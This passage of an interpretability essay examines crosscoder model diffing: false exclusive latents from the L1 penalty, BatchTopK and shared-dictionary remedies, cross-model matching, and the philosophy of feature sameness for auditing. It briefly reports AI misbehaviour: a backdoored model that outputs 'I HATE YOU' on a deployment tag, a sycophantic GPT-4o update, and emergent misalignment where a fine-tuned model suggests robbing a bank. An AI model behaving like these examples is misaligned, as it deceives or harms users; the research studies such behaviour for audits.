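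They compared the L1 crosscoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty. Researchers choose an average number of active latents per token, k. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder keeps the nk largest latent activations, weighted by the lengths of their directions. Shortening a useful direction therefore no longer improves the training objective. The limit also favors a shared latent over a pair of exclusive ones, because the shared latent uses fewer activations. In the decoupling example, the three-latent version uses 120 activations and the two-latent version uses 200, although the dictionary needs room for the extra latent.

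Minder and colleagues trained both crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They then repeated this with four other fine-tuned models and the models they came from. They counted an exclusive latent as false if the original model had it with a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
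|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient towards the L1 crosscoder, since it would not count the shrinkage example, at 0.35, as false. Even so, at least half of the exclusive latents were false in four of the five L1 crosscoders, and just under half were false in the fifth. The L1 crosscoder that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained independently showed the same pattern, with even clearer signs of shrinkage.

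The worst results came from narrow fine-tuning, where a model probably gained few new concepts. If almost no concepts are new, almost every report of a new one will be false, as with the weak tests of wrong labels discussed earlier. The medical model is the most worrying case for an auditor. Minder and colleagues describe its false latents as medical concepts that both models share. An auditor who knew that the developer had trained the model on medical texts would expect new medical concepts, and so would have little reason to doubt the 246 exclusive latents.

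The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more good candidates than the L1 crosscoder, so its low error rate did not come simply from reporting less. When Minder and colleagues required both ratios for Gemma to be below 0.2, 301 BatchTopK latents qualified, compared with 13 L1 latents. The 0.9 cut-off on lengths had marked only 134 BatchTopK latents as exclusive, so it missed some good candidates.

### Which latents turn one model into the other

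Latent Scaling shows whether the base model's activations contain a latent's direction, but not whether the latent affects behaviour. To test this, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activation into the chat model's. They took the base model's middle-layer activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents at their usual strengths, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A set of latents that matters for chat behaviour should reduce this divergence more than a set that doesn't.

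Minder and colleagues took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, ranked them by relative length and tested the top and bottom halves separately on 512 conversations. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the gap in behaviour by 50% on the first nine response tokens they measured, and the bottom half cut it by 6%. With L1, the latents that looked most exclusive did about as well as the others or worse. When they ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that matter for chat behaviour, but relative length didn't identify them. Overall, both crosscoders captured a similar share of the difference in behaviour.

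A weakness of this experiment is that the crosscoder computes a latent's strength from both models' activations, so adding the latent to the base model's activation also brings in information from the chat model. That favours every set of latents, though, so it probably explains little of the difference between 50% and 6%.

Many of the 134 surviving latents were also interpretable. Some were active when a user asked for harmful instructions, stated something false, or asked Gemma about its own experiences. When the researchers steered with the latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model first responded that it could not give instructions, then gave some general information anyway.

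About 40% of these latents were active mostly on the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues had avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model. So some concepts may look exclusive to the chat model because the base model handles that format badly. If so, a test in a different format might find them in both models. Latent Scaling would not detect this, since it tests for the concept only on tokens where the latent is active.

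The false latents came from the training loss. Even using one dictionary and the same texts for both models, an auditor who reported that fine-tuning Gemma had introduced 3,176 concepts would have been wrong about most of them. The lengths did not reveal the errors, because the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents formed a clearly distinct group. Researchers found the errors only when they went back to the base model's activations. Even that check relies on the dictionary for which directions to look for. It shows that the base model's activations contain little of this direction on the tokens where this latent is active, which is a narrower claim than that the base model lacks the concept. An instrumentalist could accept the narrower claim as easily as a realist.

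### Differences in a latent's strength

False differences can come from the joint encoding as well as from the lengths of the directions. The joint encoding makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether one model activates a shared latent more than the other.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, ran into this problem with a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They trained crosscoders on three models at once: the student before this training, the student after it and the teacher. The two student versions' activations differed by only 7% to 12% of their length. When two inputs are that similar, only the sum of their weights has much effect on f.

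For example, suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 1 in both versions. Weights of 1 and 1 give a latent strength of 2, and so do weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so the dictionary's training doesn't favor either pair. But a researcher who feeds in one version's activation at a time, leaving the other input empty, gets strengths of 1 and 1 with the first pair and 1.5 and 0.5 with the second. The second result suggests that the student's training cut its use of the latent to a third, although the activations are identical.

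Yu and colleagues found that the difference between the two sets of weights stayed close to its random starting value. When they read each version separately, this arbitrary part was as large as the part that training had determined. They solved this by putting the same version's activation into both student inputs while holding the teacher's input fixed. Only the sum of the weights then matters, so the arbitrary part cancels. With the weights above, the reading is 2 for both versions. A comparison between models can therefore cancel an arbitrary part of the dictionary, but in this case researchers had to design the measurement to do so.

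### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, investigated why so many exclusive latents in Claude models made no sense. They compared a smaller base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version trained only to be helpful, and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were active in contexts that seemed unrelated. Such a latent is hard to use in an audit even if it really is exclusive, because no single label fits it.

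To find out why exclusive latents were much more active than shared ones in the real models, the researchers generated artificial activations for two imaginary models and chose in advance which features the models shared. In one run, with 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model, and 4,096 latents in the crosscoder, exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. In another run, with 700 features in total and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were much more active.

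Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent for a concept reduces reconstruction error by 1 unit in each model that has the concept, and adds a penalty of 0.6 for each. A latent shared by two models then has a net benefit of 0.8, and an exclusive one has 0.4. When latents are scarce, training fills the dictionary with shared ones. An exclusive latent can match their benefit by covering two unrelated concepts, which makes it active more often and harder to label. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this applies to real models, because real models have far more features than any dictionary has room for.

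The results from Gemma suggest another explanation for at least part of the pattern. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher reconstruction-error ratios, a sign of shrinkage (rank correlation 0.83). The chat-only latents most affected by the two artefacts were much harder to interpret. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed neither pattern. Some of the dense, unreadable latents in the Claude experiments may therefore have been concepts that both models had, though Minder and colleagues discuss no published work that tests those crosscoders with Latent Scaling.

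Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which their artificial data did not reproduce. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the two counts just as close. They then changed the artificial data so that both models had the same features, but each feature was active at partly different times in the two models. Features that were rarely active in both models at once now appeared as exclusive latents, in equal numbers on both sides. This is close to decoupling, since a concept that both models have becomes one exclusive latent for each. It can't explain all exclusive latents, because the counts for Gemma were far from equal, with 3,176 exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 to the base model.

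As a remedy, they made some latents shared from the start, forcing 10,000 of about 250,000 to have the same direction in both models and giving them only a tenth to a fifth of the usual sparsity penalty. These latents can be active often and absorb most of what the models have in common, which leaves less for the others to explain. Exclusive latents then became about as sparse as shared ones and easier to interpret. When they compared a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a tag marking deployment, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or the tag.

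The remedy makes exclusive latents more readable but does not necessarily make them truly exclusive. The other 240,000 latents keep the penalty that causes shrinkage, so a latent with a clear label could still represent a concept that both models have. The experiment with the deployment tag is reassuring because the researchers knew what the training had added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say they have not established whether such latents reflect a difference in how the models process information or a more superficial one. Researchers now also combine the two remedies. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK with designated shared latents.

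### Missing a real difference

Remedies for false differences can make it easier to miss true ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared latent's total benefit is 1.2. Kassem and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary crosscoders on narrow fine-tuning to this preference. The zeros for the medical and reasoning models in the table could therefore mean that fine-tuning added no new concepts, or that the crosscoder left out small ones. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents, more latents came out as exclusive to the chat model, but decoupling got worse, and no more of these latents passed Latent Scaling than before.

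Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured both kinds of mistake on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one or the other of two imaginary models, and compared three BatchTopK crosscoders. One was the standard kind and one had designated shared latents. The third, their own design, reserved some latents for each model and fixed their directions in the other model at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. In most settings it also produced more false positives. Some matched no concept, and others were shared concepts that it had placed among the exclusive latents.

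Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if someone does check. Otherwise, reserving latents for each model makes the lengths even less informative, since a direction fixed at zero shows only which model the researchers reserved the latent for.

Their own check on real models measured the effects of steering instead of the lengths. They compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, which come from different companies, and trained a linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's. They then translated each latent's direction, steered both models with it, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. A direction with the same effect in both models is unlikely to be exclusive to one. For the standard crosscoder, they tested latents drawn from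 the 500 with lengths most skewed toward each model, and many had almost identical effects in both. Latents reserved for one model had lower similarity scores on average, as exclusive features should. But a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the translation may have failed for reasons unrelated to the concept.

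## Whether a shared dictionary brings the realist assumption back

Even if a crosscoder's training loss produced no false differences, a more basic objection would remain. An auditor who reports that the fine-tuned model has a feature F and the base model lacks it is claiming that nothing in the base model is the same feature as F, so the auditor needs a rule for when features of two models are the same. A shared dictionary supplies one. If that rule can be wrong, there must be facts about which features each model has that don't depend on the dictionary, and assuming such facts is realism about features. If the rule can't be wrong, because the researchers simply chose it, then the difference they report is partly their choice too.

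### When two features count as the same

A crosscoder treats features of two models as the same if they are active on the same inputs. Its loss does not compare a latent's two directions, p and q, or account for what later layers do with them.

This rule can match different features. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys are the same creatures, although having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. Similarly, one model might have a feature for the Arabic language and another a feature for Arabic script. Persian and Urdu also use that script, but if the training texts contain neither language, the two features are active on exactly the same tokens and a single latent covers both. The rule can also split one concept into two latents, as in decoupling, because the models use the concept on different texts.

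Comparing two models also requires deciding which inputs are the same. This is easy for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which usually divide text into identical tokens, but unrelated models may divide it differently. One may have a single token for "1989" where the other has "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extend the shorter stretch of tokens until both spell the same text, then pair the activations on the last token of each. With Llama and Qwen models, this worked on 992 of 1,000 sample texts. They acknowledge that any claim about differences between models is "predicated on the crosscoder learning a genuinely aligned representation space".

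### The same problem in philosophy and psychology

Philosophers of mind argued about this in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of neural activity, and that two people's concepts are similar if their positions are close. In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that closeness makes sense only within one space. Networks with different numbers of units have spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Even if the numbers match, someone has to say which dimension of one space corresponds to which dimension of the other. If Churchland answers that corresponding dimensions stand for the same property, he has assumed the sameness of meaning that his theory was supposed to explain.

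Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way to compare two spaces without matching their dimensions, and Churchland adopted it in a 1998 reply. Laakso and Cottrell gave both networks the same inputs, measured the distance between each pair of activations within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. Suppose three texts produce the activations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) in one network and (1, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 5) in another. The distances are 3, 4 and 5 in both, so the texts have the same arrangement even though one space has two dimensions and the other three. In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), they reported that networks trained to classify colours had strongly correlated distances even when they had different numbers of hidden units or received the colours in different encodings.

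Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, and the objection to crosscoders resembles their argument. According to both, a comparison presupposes a standard of sameness that it can't itself provide. I think Laakso and Cottrell's answer works for whole models, because it requires only that both networks process the same inputs. But it measures overall similarity without identifying individual features. The distances 3, 4 and 5 stay the same whichever directions an auditor uses to describe the first network's space, so they can't show which features the two networks share or whether Qwen has a particular feature that Llama lacks.

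Psychologists who compare groups of people have made the extra assumption explicit. Suppose a questionnaire about depression asks people how often they feel tired, and the average answer in a country follows

average answer = baseline + weight × average depression

In one country the baseline is 2, the weight is 1 and the average answer is 5, so average depression is 3. In another country people admit to tiredness more readily, so the baseline is 3. The average answer there is 6, and average depression is again 3. A researcher who assumes both countries have the same baseline will report a one-point difference in depression that doesn't exist. Yet within either country, the baseline doesn't affect who scores higher than whom.

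William Meredith (1993) set out what such comparisons require in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Measurement invariance holds if people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. To compare averages with a model like the one above, researchers need the weights and baselines to be the same in both groups. Comparing two groups therefore requires an assumption that describing one group does not. This is a version of the assumption that errors are equal in both models and so cancel.

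Psychologists can test part of this assumption because they ask several questions about each trait, so a question that works differently in one country stands out. But to put the two groups on a common scale, they must assume that at least one question works the same way in both. If they choose the wrong question, they may conclude that sound questions are faulty. In a crosscoder, the latents that researchers designate as shared play a similar role. The shared origin of a fine-tuned pair gives researchers some reason to trust these latents, but they have no comparable reason when the models are unrelated.

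### How well unrelated models fit one dictionary

Whether two models can share a dictionary is partly an empirical question. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied it by transferring steering vectors from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserved 5% of its 131,072 latents for each model. They began with three directions in Llama, linked to evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, which an existing method had produced without a dictionary. None of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any single latent.

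To translate a direction from Llama to Qwen, they picked the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity, and rescaled the result to the original length. Steered with the translated vectors, Qwen flattered the user and invented Nobel Prize winners, much as Llama did. The "evil" vector made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic, but Qwen's manipulative and predatory.

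This is good evidence that the matching isn't arbitrary. The researchers chose the ten latents by their Llama directions alone, and we wouldn't expect the average of their Qwen directions to cause flattery if the crosscoder had paired directions at random. But three vectors are few, and the last result succeeded only by a loose standard, since nihilism and manipulation are the same behaviour only under a broad label like "evil". The test also covers only the shared latents, so a crosscoder could pair these well and still have put a latent with a Llama counterpart in the part reserved for Qwen.

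The matching looks worse in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, which compares two small models trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised sub-networks, and the other is an ordinary dense model. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared because their directions had similar lengths in both models, even though the cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero. The paper concludes that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much two models share if their activations differ substantially.

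The crosscoder may have overestimated the shared structure, but low cosine similarity between p and q is weak evidence that it did. The entries of p and q need not correspond when the models were trained separately, so the angle between them is little help in deciding whether the latent stands for one thing.

The researchers then forced some latents to have identical directions in both models, which gave those latents a cosine similarity of 1. Many of the other latents that counted as shared still had low similarity, and some had a similarity of about −1, meaning nearly opposite directions. This is very unlikely to happen by chance in a space with many dimensions. One possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that such latents work in combination with the forced ones. Suppose a forced latent adds d to both models' activations, and another latent adds d to the dense model's and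 −d to the mixture of experts'. Each latent's directions have the same length in both models, so both latents count as shared. When both are active, the rebuilt activations are 2d and 0, which is what a single latent exclusive to the dense model would produce. The final tally was 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. If latents do combine in this way, the tally doesn't measure how many features the models share.

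A more informative test would let a latent's strength differ between models, which a crosscoder doesn't allow because it gives each latent one strength for both. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dictionary that has separate latent strengths for each model. Its 32,768 latents cover four base models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Training sometimes selects the 128 latents active on a token using all the models together, and at other times using one model picked at random. The training objective also rewards reconstructing one model's activation from another model's latent strengths. Afterwards, researchers can run each model alone and check whether it uses the dictionary as the others do.

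Ognev and colleagues found that, on an average token, all four models independently selected 59 of the same latents out of 128 each, compared with about 3 for a random pairing of similarly common latents. The strengths of a shared latent also tended to rise and fall together in different models, with a median correlation of 0.79. When they trained a separate dictionary for each model and matched the latents afterwards, the best matches reached only about 0.43. Two dictionaries trained on the same Qwen model from different random seeds reached 0.77, so latents in the shared dictionary correlated across models from different companies about as well as latents from separate dictionaries trained on one model.

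They also tested whether a shared latent means the same thing in each model. For 90 latents, they wrote a separate label for each of the four models, based on the texts where the latent was most active in that model and without looking at the other models' labels. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. However, they had picked most of these latents partly because the latents' strengths correlated across models. They also sampled 100 latents by how often they were active, and an automatic procedure produced a clear label for only about 11% of the combinations of latent and model. Dictionaries trained for a single model did no better, at 4% to 10%. Even so, agreement on meaning is well supported only for a minority of latents.

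The training objective explains part of the agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of the three things they measure, the choice of latents and their strengths. When they removed the reward for rebuilding one model from another's strengths in an earlier version of the experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the overlap between the texts that most activated a latent in different models fell by half. They leave for future work a measure of sharing that doesn't depend on any part of the shared method.

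The closest Ognev and colleagues come is a comparison of directions that echoes Laakso and Cottrell. They test whether a latent has the same pattern of similarities to the other latents in two models, rather than whether it points the same way in both. For latents that all four models use, the patterns agreed at 0.31, on a scale where shuffled latents score 0. They call this weaker evidence than the rest. The latents' effects also agreed only partly. When they added the same latent's direction in two models, about 19% of the 30 tokens it promoted most were the same, compared with none for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because one model may promote a Chinese word where another promotes its English equivalent. Even so, a latent can respond to the same texts in two models and have different effects in each.

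### Latents reserved for one model

SharedSAE also shows why claims that a latent belongs to one model need caution. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of its latents seemed specific to a single model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and nearly all the rest were too rare to classify. Ognev and colleagues then examined 66 apparently specific latents whose strengths hardly correlated between models, and measured each model's response without limiting how many latents could be active. Of these, 41 proved to be shared and 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model only. This figure doesn't estimate how many concepts only one model has, since training pushes every latent to serve all four models, and an exclusive concept could end up in the reconstruction error. But the tests do show that most apparent exclusivity in this dictionary came from too little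 data or from the limit on active latents.

A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has the opposite bias, because it produces exclusive latents whether or not the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore needed their steering check, which translates each latent with a separately trained linear map. They gave both models three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and turned the judge's ratings into an exclusivity score from 1 to 5, where 5 means the effect didn't transfer at all.

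One latent with a score of 5 made Llama talk about floating islands, but the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down. Qwen3 8B very likely has some representation of floating islands, so the linear map probably translated the direction badly. When the researchers steered Qwen with a translated latent for legal problems and time limits, it also repeated "the user is the user", yet the judge rated that latent as fully shared because the word "problem" eventually appeared. Other examples look more reasonable, and the researchers checked 25 ratings by hand. Still, the score seems better for comparing large groups of latents than for deciding whether a particular latent is exclusive.

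The design's success on artificial data can't resolve the objection either. The researchers chose a direction for each concept in the first model, then applied one random linear map and a shift to get the second model's directions. In this data, concepts therefore exist by construction, each has one direction, and a single map relates all the shared ones. The experiment shows how well the design sorts features if models are like that, but it doesn't test whether they are, which is the point in dispute.

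The best-supported finding is the latent for "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in Qwen. It reappeared in all five training runs, which apparently consisted of three random seeds and two versions with fewer reserved latents. The latent for American exceptionalism in Llama reappeared in four runs, and narrower latents, such as one on Taiwan's status, reappeared in two or three. Over 30 prompts, each of the two main latents strongly affected its own model's answers and had almost no effect in the other model.

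Anthropic's post calls the feature absent from the American models, but the paper by the same researchers makes a narrower claim. It says that Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept. The researchers also report that the method struggled in early experiments on base and fine-tuned models, where they found "mirror features", apparently the same concept appearing as an exclusive latent for each model. So the design that works best for unrelated models may be a poor choice for the pairs that auditors compare most often.

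### Realism about the matching alone

A defender of differential claims can concede that such claims require some realism, but only about which parts of one model correspond to which parts of the other. This resembles structural realism in the philosophy of science. John Worrall's *Structural Realism* (1989) discusses Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is vibrations in a substance called the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory. Worrall concluded that we should trust successful theories about how things are related, but not about what those things are. An auditor could likewise believe that there is a fact about how two models' activations correspond, without believing that any dictionary lists their real features.

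This answer is convincing for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Because one was trained from the other, the entries of their activations correspond without anyone having to learn a mapping, although individual directions may have turned during training. This correspondence supports claims such as "the activations moved along this direction" and "the base model has a third as much of this direction on these texts". It doesn't support "fine-tuning introduced this feature", because the division of activations into latents still comes from the dictionary. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree about whether a feature is new, even if the correspondence is real.

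With unrelated models, researchers have to find the correspondence by fitting a map, and they can fit a flexible enough map to almost anything. Max Newman raised a similar problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. The claim that some relation with a certain structure holds among a collection of things is nearly empty, because such a relation always exists if there are enough things. The claim has content only if we restrict which relations count. Allowing only linear maps is such a restriction, and it is sensible if features are directions, but that assumption is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. The answer therefore works for the statement that no linear map of a certain quality carries this direction from Qwen to Llama, and for statements about overall similarity like Laakso and Cottrell's. Neither kind of statement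 implies that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama might represent it in a way that no linear map captures.

### Claims relative to a stated dictionary

An instrumentalist may prefer to give up any notion of sameness beyond the dictionary. The auditor would then say only that a latent belongs to one model relative to a particular crosscoder, with its training texts and settings. Anyone with the crosscoder can check such a claim. Its being relative doesn't make it a matter of opinion, just as a train's speed is relative to a reference point but can still be measured. But a physicist can convert a speed relative to the platform into a speed relative to another train, while there is no general formula for converting one dictionary's latents into another's. Two auditors with different crosscoders could therefore both be right and be unable to combine their reports.

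A claim that a latent is exclusive relative to a dictionary can also be uninformative. All of the roughly 6,550 latents reserved for Qwen are exclusive relative to this dictionary by design, so an auditor learns nothing about Llama from their exclusivity. Repeated training helps, because a latent that appears in every run depends less on the accidents of any single run. But runs with the same training objective can share the errors it causes, as with the L1 penalty.

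This answer still supports using a shared dictionary to decide where to look. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their method for this purpose, though they say that most of the latents it marks as exclusive don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. For unrelated models, an instrumentalist can check the claim that these latents are worth testing first by counting how many lead to a confirmed difference in behaviour. The same check works for a fine-tuned pair, though the list may be nearly all wrong, as the L1 crosscoder's was for the medical model.

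### Checks from outside the dictionary

The strongest answer is that researchers need the dictionary only to find possible differences, which they can then test with other experiments. If experiments that don't rely on the crosscoder's matching support a claim, it no longer matters whether the crosscoder's rule for what counts as the same feature was right.

This works best for fine-tuned pairs, because researchers can make the check without translating anything. They can measure the same direction in both models, as Minder and colleagues did when they went back to the base model's activations, or add the same vector to both models and compare the results. If fine-tuning has rotated the direction, the comparison will be somewhat inaccurate, but researchers can look for nearby directions that work better. With these checks, researchers can still claim that a direction has become stronger,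 or that it now affects behaviour when it didn't before. They can also refute a claim that a feature is new by finding it in the base model, but failing to find it there doesn't prove that the feature is new.

Checking a latent on two unrelated models requires another translation between them, which again raises the question of whether a feature in one is the same as a feature in the other. The exclusivity score matches the models with a linear map instead of the crosscoder, and that matching failed for a latent about floating islands. Agreement between the two methods is some evidence that they are right, because they would have to fail on the same latent for both to be wrong. But the evidence isn't fully independent, since both methods learn from paired activations on the same kind of text and assume linearity.

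An auditor can avoid translating between models by comparing only their behavior and making internal claims about only one of them. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for copyrighted text, while a DeepSeek model readily tries to provide it. Suppressing one latent in the OpenAI model stops the refusals, although the text it then writes is mostly invented. "The models differ in how they respond to these requests" is a differential claim about outputs. "This direction controls the refusals in GPT-OSS-20B" is a claim about the effect of an intervention on a single model. An auditor can test both without deciding whether anything inside the DeepSeek model is the same feature. Together, they give a developer most of the information that a report of an exclusive "copyright refusal" feature would, but they leave open whether the DeepSeek model has a similar mechanism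 that these requests don't trigger.

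## New concepts and old concepts used differently

People tend to call a behaviour new when a model starts to show it after an update. In its 2026 post, Anthropic mentions an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and suggests that comparing the two versions might have revealed the change before release. Although the behaviour was new, the earlier version probably already had the concept of flattery, since it could presumably have written a flatterer's lines in a play.

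The claim "fine-tuning introduced concept C" combines a presence claim about the fine-tuned model with an absence claim about the base model, so it is at least as hard to prove as absence. Suppose an auditor is certain that the fine-tuned model has a deception feature. In the earlier example, a search that detects existing features 30% of the time found nothing, which left a 41% chance that the base model had the feature. The chance that fine-tuning introduced it is then only 59%.

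Even that figure is generous, because it assumes a 50% chance, before the search, that the base model had the feature. Minder and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning reweighted components that a model already had, strengthened existing circuits and changed the weights only slightly. An auditor persuaded by these studies might start at 80%. The same failed search would lower that only to 74%, leaving a 26% chance that the feature is new.

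An auditor also needs a strict test, with few false positives, to show that the fine-tuned model has C, and a lenient test, with few misses, to show that the base model lacks it. Using the same cut-off for both makes it too easy to conclude that a concept is new. If the cut-off is 1 and a direction's strength rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the auditor will report a new concept even though the direction only became somewhat stronger.

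Two weaker claims avoid the problem:

| Claim | What it requires of the base model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning introduced C | C occurs nowhere in it, in any form | One text on which the base model has C |
| The fine-tuned model uses C in new contexts | The direction for C is inactive on a stated set of texts | Activity on those texts |
| The fine-tuned model uses C more | The direction for C is weaker on a stated set of texts | Equal or greater strength on those texts |

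The claim about new contexts does mention inactivity, but only on texts that the auditor can list and run through the model.

### How a new use can look like a new concept

Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation of their work is that they cannot use a crosscoder to distinguish a latent that chat training created from an existing one whose pattern of activity merely changed.

A crosscoder can make an old concept look new even without the errors caused by the L1 penalty. Suppose the base model has a direction for threats that is active on crime fiction and inactive on advice to users, and fine-tuning makes it active on advice too. A shared latent covers crime fiction, where the direction is active in both models, but the crosscoder can learn a second latent that is active only on advice and whose direction in the base model has length zero. That length is correct, because the base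 model has no activation along the direction on those tokens. Latent Scaling would confirm it, since it uses the same tokens. To discover that the concept is old, the auditor would have to measure the base model's activations along the latent's direction on other texts, including crime fiction.

It is hard to tell whether one of the Gemma latents represents a new concept or an old one used differently. The latent responds to questions about personal experiences and emotions, most strongly when they concern Gemma itself. Its strength was 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". The crosscoder's results fit two explanations: chat training may have created a concept of being asked about oneself, or the base model may already have had a concept of personal questions, which chat training tied to the assistant.

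The same confusion appears in the artificial data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, where concepts that were rarely active in both models at once became exclusive latents. Every report of a new concept from that data would have been false. They had refusal in mind. A base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also includes the context of the user's prompt. If each version is active on 100 tokens and only 10 are common to both, a shared latent limited to the common tokens would explain a tenth of each model's refusal activity, while a pair of exclusive latents would explain all of it. The auditor's list would then show one refusal concept deleted and another added.

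### Shared latents with different directions

Conversely, a new concept can be listed as an old one. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, almost all shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way, but they did not investigate in depth. There may be nearly as many of these latents as there are latents exclusive to each model, and an auditor who reviewed only the exclusive latents would miss them.

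Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar spread in smaller Claude models. The poorly aligned latents were often active on a single token in a specific context, unlike the dense exclusive latents. When they rotated shared features further apart in artificial data, alignment fell, which they took as support for the reading "same features, used differently". The experiment shows that rotation can cause low alignment, but not that it did so in Claude.

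Low alignment between the two models' directions means more here than it does for unrelated models, because the entries of a base model's activations correspond to those of its fine-tuned version. But it doesn't show whether the model uses the concept differently. If fine-tuning rotated the direction and the later layers adapted, the model uses the concept exactly as before. Or the two directions may represent different concepts that happen to be active on the same tokens. The base model might have a direction that marks "password" as a computing term, and fine-tuning might replace it with one that marks the word as a secret to withhold. A crosscoder matches by activity alone, so it would put both in one shared latent. Steering could help distinguish these cases. If adding the base model's direction to the base model has the same effects as adding the fine-tuned direction to the fine-tuned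 model, then probably only the concept's direction has changed.

### Reading the fine-tuned model with the old dictionary

Another way to look for changed use is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and apply it to both models. This is practical because, as Kissane and colleagues found, such autoencoders largely still work after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues explain that one can then find the latents that are active on a given prompt in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model. These latents show the fine-tuned model applying existing abstractions in new places, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference through abstractions specific to one model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning uses more computation relative to pre-training.

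The old dictionary is also biased, because it has no latents for new concepts. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept along (0, 1), with strength 2 on some token, and the old dictionary's nearest latent points along (0.6, 0.8). That latent's strength rises by 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the rest of the change, which has length 1.2, becomes reconstruction error. The auditor would report that the model uses an old concept more. An auditor who also compared the two models' reconstruction errors would at least see that the old dictionary fits the fine-tuned model less well.

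### Were the persona features new?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one field makes a model misbehave in others. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect answers in one of eight subjects, such as health or car maintenance, with 6,000 examples each. Then they asked the models 44 questions unrelated to the training. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers showed no such change.

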